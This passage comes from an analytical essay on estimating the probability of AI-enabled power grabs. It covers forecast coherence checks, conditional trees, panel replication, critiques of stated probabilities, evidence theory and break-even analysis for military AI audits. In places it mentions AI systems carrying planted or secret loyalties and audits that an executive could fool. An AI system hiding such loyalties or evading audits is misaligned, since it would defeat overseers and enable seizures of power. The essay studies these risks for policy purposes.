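If the organizers asked for the chance that each kind of plotter would ever succeed, the answers could add up to more than the chance of any power grab without contradiction, because a general and a chief executive might seize different countries. Asking who will carry out the first power grab avoids this. When experts also estimate the probability of each step, they always contradict themselves if their total is below the product of those probabilities, but the total can be above it because the steps may leave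 out a route to a power grab.

The analyst should send inconsistent answers back to the expert rather than fix them, because the arithmetic doesn't show which answer is wrong. An expert who says 4% by 2030 and 3% by 2040 might have misread one of the dates, or might have answered the second question for the 2030s alone, in which case the figure for 2040 should be about 7%.

These checks apply to individual experts, not to the panel's medians. Suppose three experts divide the risk between rulers and company leaders as 0% and 6%, 6% and 0%, and 1% and 1%. Their totals are 6%, 6% and 2%, and each expert is consistent. But the panel's medians are 1% for rulers, 1% for company leaders and 6% overall, which looks like a mistake because the two parts don't add up to the total. Arithmetic means do add up.

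Coherence is also a low standard. An expert who says 0.1% by 2030 and 0.2% by 2040 passes, and so does one who says 10% and 20%. The checks can rule out an incoherent forecast, but they can't show which of these two is more accurate.

### Near-term indicators and conditional trees

An analyst can learn more by linking the distant forecast to events that will soon be settled. Suppose that in December 2026 a panel considers whether a certain country will, within two years, pass a law requiring independent loyalty tests for all military AI. One expert gives these probabilities:

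- The law passes: 40%
- A power grab occurs by 2040, if the law passes: 3%
- A power grab occurs by 2040, if it doesn't: 8%

Together they imply an overall probability of 40% × 3% + 60% × 8% = 6%, which should match the expert's direct forecast. In two years the expert should revise that forecast to 3% or 8%, depending on what the country does.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result from the opposite direction. The analyst asks how likely the law would be if a power grab were going to happen, and how likely if not. This expert's figures imply 20% and 41.3%. If the law passes, the new odds of a power grab are:

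(0.06 / 0.94) × (0.20 / 0.413) = 0.031

Odds of 0.031 are a probability of 3%, as before. An expert whose answers to the reversed questions imply a very different probability probably hasn't thought through how the law and the risk are connected.

A conditional tree is a diagram of several such events, showing how much each would raise or lower the probability of the final outcome. The events worth including are those that could go either way and would change the estimate a lot. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure this as value of information, using a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy:

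H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when someone is certain and 1 when the probability is 50%. An indicator's value is the amount by which learning the answer should reduce entropy on average. For the law on loyalty tests, this is:

H(6%) − 40% × H(3%) − 60% × H(8%) = 0.327 − 0.078 − 0.241 = 0.008

The law would therefore remove less than 3% of the expert's uncertainty, even though the expert thinks it would halve the risk.

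Experienced researchers haven't found indicators that do much better. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters made conditional forecasts. Among the questions they compared with existing ones, the best was about AI causing large numbers of deaths without an effective response. It removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, while the best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms removed only 0.28%.

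The runner-up, at 3.55%, is whether AI systems will take away basic rights on a large scale by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election or freezing the assets of at least 1% of its population for more than a year. A panel on power grabs could reuse this question, but it would have to re-estimate the value for its own outcome. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction from AI together with four of the study's indicators.

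The rankings are tentative. Only eight forecasters took part, and they gave some of their answers in a minute or less. The researchers found the experts through personal recommendations, and most of those interviewed put the chance of extinction above 10%. The scores also depend on what people say would change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues want to see whether the forecasters update as they predicted once the 2030 questions resolve.

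Dai and colleagues measured how much indicators actually changed beliefs. They had eight AI models propose indicators for 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before each indicator resolved with its average in the 24 hours after. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, and the weaker models' scores were indistinguishable from it. More capable models did better, so newer ones may have improved on this. Still, the result suggests that many plausible-sounding indicators would barely change anyone's forecast.

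### What an indicator tests

When the two years are up, the analyst can score the 40% forecast for the law. One forecast proves little, but scoring dozens from a panel will show whether its members understand near-term politics and AI. The 3% and 8% will still be untested. If the law makes no difference because a chief executive can easily fool the tests, the expert will update in the wrong direction and may never find out.

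The law's passage also does not help us choose between two experts who gave it the same probability, even if one thinks a power grab is ten times as likely as the other does.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for estimates of a policy's effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives but still predicts more deaths if a mandate passes, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. A parliament might similarly pass the loyalty-testing law because somebody had just discovered a secretly loyal weapon system. An expert with this in mind might say 9% if the law passes and 4% if it doesn't, which also averages to 6%. A legislator would be wrong to conclude from these figures that the law would increase the risk.

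To estimate a policy's effect, Karger and colleagues ask for the probability of an outcome if the policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed, and compare this with a baseline forecast. A panel on power grabs should ask both this question and the ordinary conditional one, and label them clearly. It should use the ordinary conditional forecast to update on news, and show parliament the other. Unlike the forecast for the law itself, the estimate of its effect can never be checked directly, because nobody will see the same country with and without the law.

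### Replication with a second panel

The remaining option is to repeat the whole exercise with different people. Someone else should recruit the second panel from other organizations, and its members shouldn't see the first panel's answers before giving their own. Dividing one group of recruits into two teams, as in the Covid study, is a weaker test because the same person chose everybody.

If one panel estimates 6% and the other 5%, the result probably doesn't depend much on who accepted the invitation or who was most persuasive in the discussion. That would be worth knowing, since the two human panels that answered the malware questions disagreed by far more. Agreement would show only that the procedure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar answers when repeated. Those answers could still be wrong, as they were when the Covid forecasters shared an underestimate.

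Agreement between two panels is stronger evidence when they are less likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their forecasts is only as accurate as 1.1 independent panels, by the same formula that applies to panels of language models. Two panels of AI safety researchers who have read the same reports could easily have errors this correlated. Agreement between those researchers and a panel of military historians and procurement officials would be more persuasive, if the second group had not taken its estimates from the first.

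Two panels can also agree because they answered the same questionnaire. If both give percentages, they may share any distortion that format causes. The organizers could test for this by giving half of each panel a different format.

Disagreement between panels is easier to interpret than agreement. If one panel says 2% and the other says 12%, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 2.4 or more, whatever the true probability. The organizers can then exchange the panels' written reasons and see whether one considered a route that the other missed. They should publish the original estimates alongside any revisions, because the panels are no longer independent once they have read each other's reasons.

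## Objections to stating a probability at all, and the alternatives

If two careful panels give estimates as far apart as 2% and 12%, some critics would conclude that governments should ignore both. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write about human extinction, but most of their argument also applies to power grabs.

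### The case against a number

Forecasters can justify a probability to a skeptic by counting similar past events, calculating it from a theory, or pointing to their own record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

Car insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide no information about whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent system. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Power grabs are less unique than extinction because coups are related events, but the analyst still has to choose which coups to count.

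A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises. No similar relationship lets forecasters use the frequency of small abuses of AI in government to estimate the risk that someone will use AI to seize a state.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events from forecasters' records. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of having the better logarithmic score.

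That overstates the difficulty, because their two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect their scores in much the same way, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every event had a true probability below 1%, the number would fall to a little over 1,000. Someone could collect that many by forecasting coups in 100 stable countries for about 11 years, although the outcomes would not be fully independent. But this would test forecasts of ordinary coups, not AI-enabled ones.

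Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, also questions in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* whether anyone has predictive expertise when the outcome depends on individual and social behavior. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), also by Morgan, discusses when elicitation is sensible. Morgan sees elicitation as no cheap substitute for research, but thinks it can help when a decision can't wait for the research to be finished.

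The remaining objection is that stating a probability can give a guess too much authority, because people tend to assume that a number comes from a method. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses probabilities of an AI catastrophe in an economic model to estimate how much a planner would pay to eliminate the risk. The paper describes these inputs as rough guesses, loosely tied to experts' own guesses, but somebody who saw only the result might not realize this. William Sutherland and Mark Burgman likewise warn, in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, that policymakers use expert evidence "as though it were data". They recommend testing the experts, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is impossible for this kind of risk.

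Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government must be able to justify its policies to the people they burden, so a company that loses the right to publish its AI model deserves a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. This objection is weaker for some safeguards against power grabs, such as a law requiring audits of military AI. Such a law mainly restricts the government and its suppliers, and democracies routinely limit the power of their armies without first estimating the chance of a coup.

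### How well the replies work

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have experts state their fears in words. But Morgan reports that members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed widely when they put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among members by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". A minister who hears that a power grab is "unlikely" therefore has little idea what probability the adviser means.

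This is a good reason not to replace numbers with words, but it doesn't show that the numbers are well founded. An adviser who says 2% is being clear but may still be guessing. Listeners can also misjudge numbers, as suggested by Lina Khan's 15% chance of extinction, which she offered as an optimistic estimate.

Precise probabilities can be informative. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to study whether precision makes analysis more predictive, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, list finer response scales among the ways to improve forecasts. But according to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, the organizers of the tournament behind the Good Judgment Project chose questions about events they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. The paper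 concedes that methods for improving forecasts probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows where they stop helping. These results are therefore better evidence for distinguishing 30% from 40% than for distinguishing 1% from 2%.

Another reply is that governments can't avoid judging probabilities, because every decision about a risk depends on one. Johns Hopkins APL observes that the arguments for missile defense and for deep cuts in nuclear weapons both depend on a judgment, usually intuitive, that deterrence is unreliable. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers add that a government can't take expensive precautions against every imaginable disaster. If it refuses to compare probabilities, anyone with a frightening enough story can veto a new technology.

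Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Still, a decision implies much less than a forecast does. A parliament that rejects a safeguard has shown only that it thinks the risk is too low to justify the safeguard, which may mean 3% or 0.003%. This reply justifies asking whether the probability is above some threshold, but not reporting it as 6%.

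The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey in which 61% of national security professionals put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would question continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. Only 40% gave at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe killing ten million people by 2050. If both figures cover the same respondents and the same event, at least 21% thought the chance was below 5% but still high enough to question that pursuit. People can therefore agree on a probability and disagree about policy, because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers would have analysts estimate the probability and elected officials set the threshold.

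Numbers also make disagreement visible. The Carnegie Endowment notes that measuring how far forecasters and nuclear experts disagree gives some idea of how uncertain their forecasts are. Narayanan and Kapoor use the enormous spread of extinction estimates as evidence against relying on any of them, which they could not have done if everybody had written "unlikely". But seeing a disagreement doesn't settle it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to their essay by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that numbers let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. That works because outcomes in AI progress arrive soon, but forecasts of the first power grab can't be checked against earlier ones.

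Some researchers reject the idea that a probability can be unknown. They hold that a probability describes a person's uncertainty, so an expert who is uncertain always has one. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on forecasting sea-level rise, dismisses "deep uncertainty" as an excuse for returning to unstructured guessing, and points out that risk analysts have dealt with poor data and untested models for more than 50 years. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) likewise holds that experts can put a probability on any well-defined question, but only if some relevant evidence exists.

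Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that probabilities for unique events make sense in principle, but they object that these particular probabilities rest on too little evidence. EFSA's condition suggests that a panel could respond by stating how much evidence it has for each step, which a single probability does not show. Experts have some evidence about how armies behave in coups and how often auditors find planted loyalties, but much less about whether an executive would ever plant one.

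### Separating ignorance from evidence

The simplest alternative is a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance of an AI model producing inaccurate information at between 25% and 50% rather than, say, 40%. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* also lets experts give only a bound, such as "less than 5%". A range shows that the estimate is imprecise, but not whether the low end reflects evidence of safety or a lack of research.

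Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, also called evidence theory. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. One side definitely has a star, and as many as four could, because the three hidden sides might also have stars. A person who had to give a single probability of rolling a star might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one.

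Lohn divides an expert's judgment into three shares that add up to 1:

- **C**, the strength of the evidence that the event will happen
- **N**, the strength of the evidence that it won't
- **I**, ignorance

For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. *Belief* in the event is C, and its *plausibility* is 1 − N, the share that the evidence against it doesn't rule out. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

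Suppose a scholar of coups and an auditor of AI systems both give a 2% chance of a power grab in some country by 2040. The scholar has studied the country's army and found strong reasons to think it would resist. The auditor has inspected only a few of the army's AI systems. The last three rows of the table show their judgments combined using the rules Lohn describes.

| | C (belief) | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
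|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup scholar | 1.8% | 88.2% | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| AI auditor | 0.2% | 9.8% | 90% | 2% | 90.2% |
| Dempster's rule | 1.6% | 89.3% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Yager's rule | 1.6% | 89.0% | 9.4% | 1.8% | 11.0% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 1% | 49% | 50% | 2% | 51% |

The two experts give the same probability, but the scholar has evidence that the risk is low, while the auditor has little evidence either way. The scholar's answer should reassure a defense minister more than the auditor's, which is mainly a reason to inspect more systems.

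Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence. Both multiply every share of one expert's judgment by every share of the other's. Multiplying a share for a power grab by a share assigned to ignorance gives evidence for a power grab, and multiplying a share for a power grab by a share against one gives conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance. The two results are close here because there is hardly any conflict. Logarithmic pooling is for experts with shared evidence. It takes the geometric mean of the two experts' values for each share and rescales the means to add up to 1.

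The choice of rule can change the combined plausibility from 11% to 51%. Under Dempster's and Yager's rules, the auditor's ignorance doesn't affect the result, so it reflects the scholar's confidence. That would be a mistake if the scholar had assumed that the army's AI systems were sound, because the auditor doesn't know whether they are. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and calls this an important shortcoming.

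Turning the three shares back into a probability also requires a convention. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes one, the pignistic probability, which divides the share assigned to ignorance among the possible outcomes. An even split raises the scholar's 2% to 6.8% and the auditor's to 45.2%. The second figure is hard to believe, since ignorance about an army's software doesn't make a power grab almost as likely as not.

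Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, find that precise probabilities can give a misleading impression of objectivity when little is known, but that methods like Lohn's depend heavily on subjective choices and have no universal standards for calibration. Lohn accepts that experts may judge belief and plausibility less accurately than probability because they have less practice with them, and recommends the method mainly for thinking and communicating clearly. A hazard can also look highly plausible merely because nobody has studied it, so high plausibility needs to be interpreted carefully.

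Lohn's two additional questions are worth asking even without the arithmetic: how strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Lohn shows that the worried group and the skeptics in the 2023 debates about AI could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, despite initial probabilities of 25% and 0.1%. The worried group would then differ from the skeptics only in seeing much less evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the two groups these questions, so we don't know whether this is what they meant.

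### Whether to audit military AI

How much precision a government needs depends on the decision. Suppose a parliament must decide whether to require independent audits, until 2040, of the AI its armed forces use. In this invented example, the audits would prevent a quarter of power grabs, and the parliament values the harm from a power grab at $2 trillion. The audits are worth requiring if:

probability without audits × 25% × $2 trillion > cost of audits

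The table shows the break-even probability, at which the two sides are equal, for three possible costs. It then compares this probability with a point estimate, a range and five experts' separate answers.

| Cost | Break-even probability | Estimate of 6% | Range of 1–10% | Experts at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 0.6% | Require | Require | Four of five above |
| $20 billion | 4% | Require | Undecided | Two of five above |
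| $60 billion | 12% | Don't require | Don't require | One of five above |

The point estimate is always enough to reach a decision, but it doesn't show how easily that decision could change. If the audits cost $3 billion, they would be worth requiring even if the 6% estimate were almost ten times too high. If they cost $20 billion, the decision would change if the estimate were slightly more than one and a half times too high.

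The audits are worthwhile across the whole range if they cost $3 billion and nowhere in it if they cost $60 billion, so in either case the parliament doesn't need an exact probability. At $20 billion, it needs either more evidence or a rule for choosing within the range. Averaging the two ends gives 5.5%, which would favor the audits, but the parliament would then be relying on a single number again. If the experts' low estimates came mostly from ignorance, Lohn's method suggests that the parliament could pay for a trial audit of a few systems before deciding.

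Morgan generally prefers to show the full spread of experts' answers without combining them, because the combined figure may represent nobody's view. The spread is most useful if audits cost $20 billion, because the experts' mean of 10.6% then favors audits and their median of 2% doesn't. An analyst who reported only one of those figures would in effect have made the parliament's decision. At $3 billion both figures favor audits, and at $60 billion neither does.

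The break-even probability depends just as much on how well the audits work. If a determined chief executive could fool almost all of them, so that they prevented only 1% of power grabs, spending $3 billion would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 15%. Tests with planted loyalties would partly measure how well the audits work, so the parliament may learn more from paying for them than from convening another panel. The break-even probability also depends on the value placed on the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if people treat a loss as practically infinite, even a tiny probability will justify any expense.

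A ranking can help the parliament choose between safeguards without an overall probability. Suppose audits would stop half of all plots by company leaders, and a rule requiring human approval for military orders would stop 30% of plots by heads of state. Suppose also that the safeguards cost the same and the plots would do equal harm. Audits are then the better choice if company plots are more than 0.6 times as likely as plots by heads of state. The experts need to judge only this ratio, which may be easier, since Bright Line Watch's experts were much better at ranking events than at estimating their probabilities. The nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues could be a model, because it asked participants to forecast how specific policies would change the risk. But a ranking can't show whether even the best safeguard is worth its cost.

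Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Audits would qualify if they paid for themselves by finding ordinary software faults and foreign sabotage, and then the parliament wouldn't need a probability. The reader who questioned their essay would also want policies that are adequate if the risk is high. If the true probability were 40%, audits that prevented a quarter of power grabs would still leave a 30% chance, and the parliament would need much stronger measures as well.
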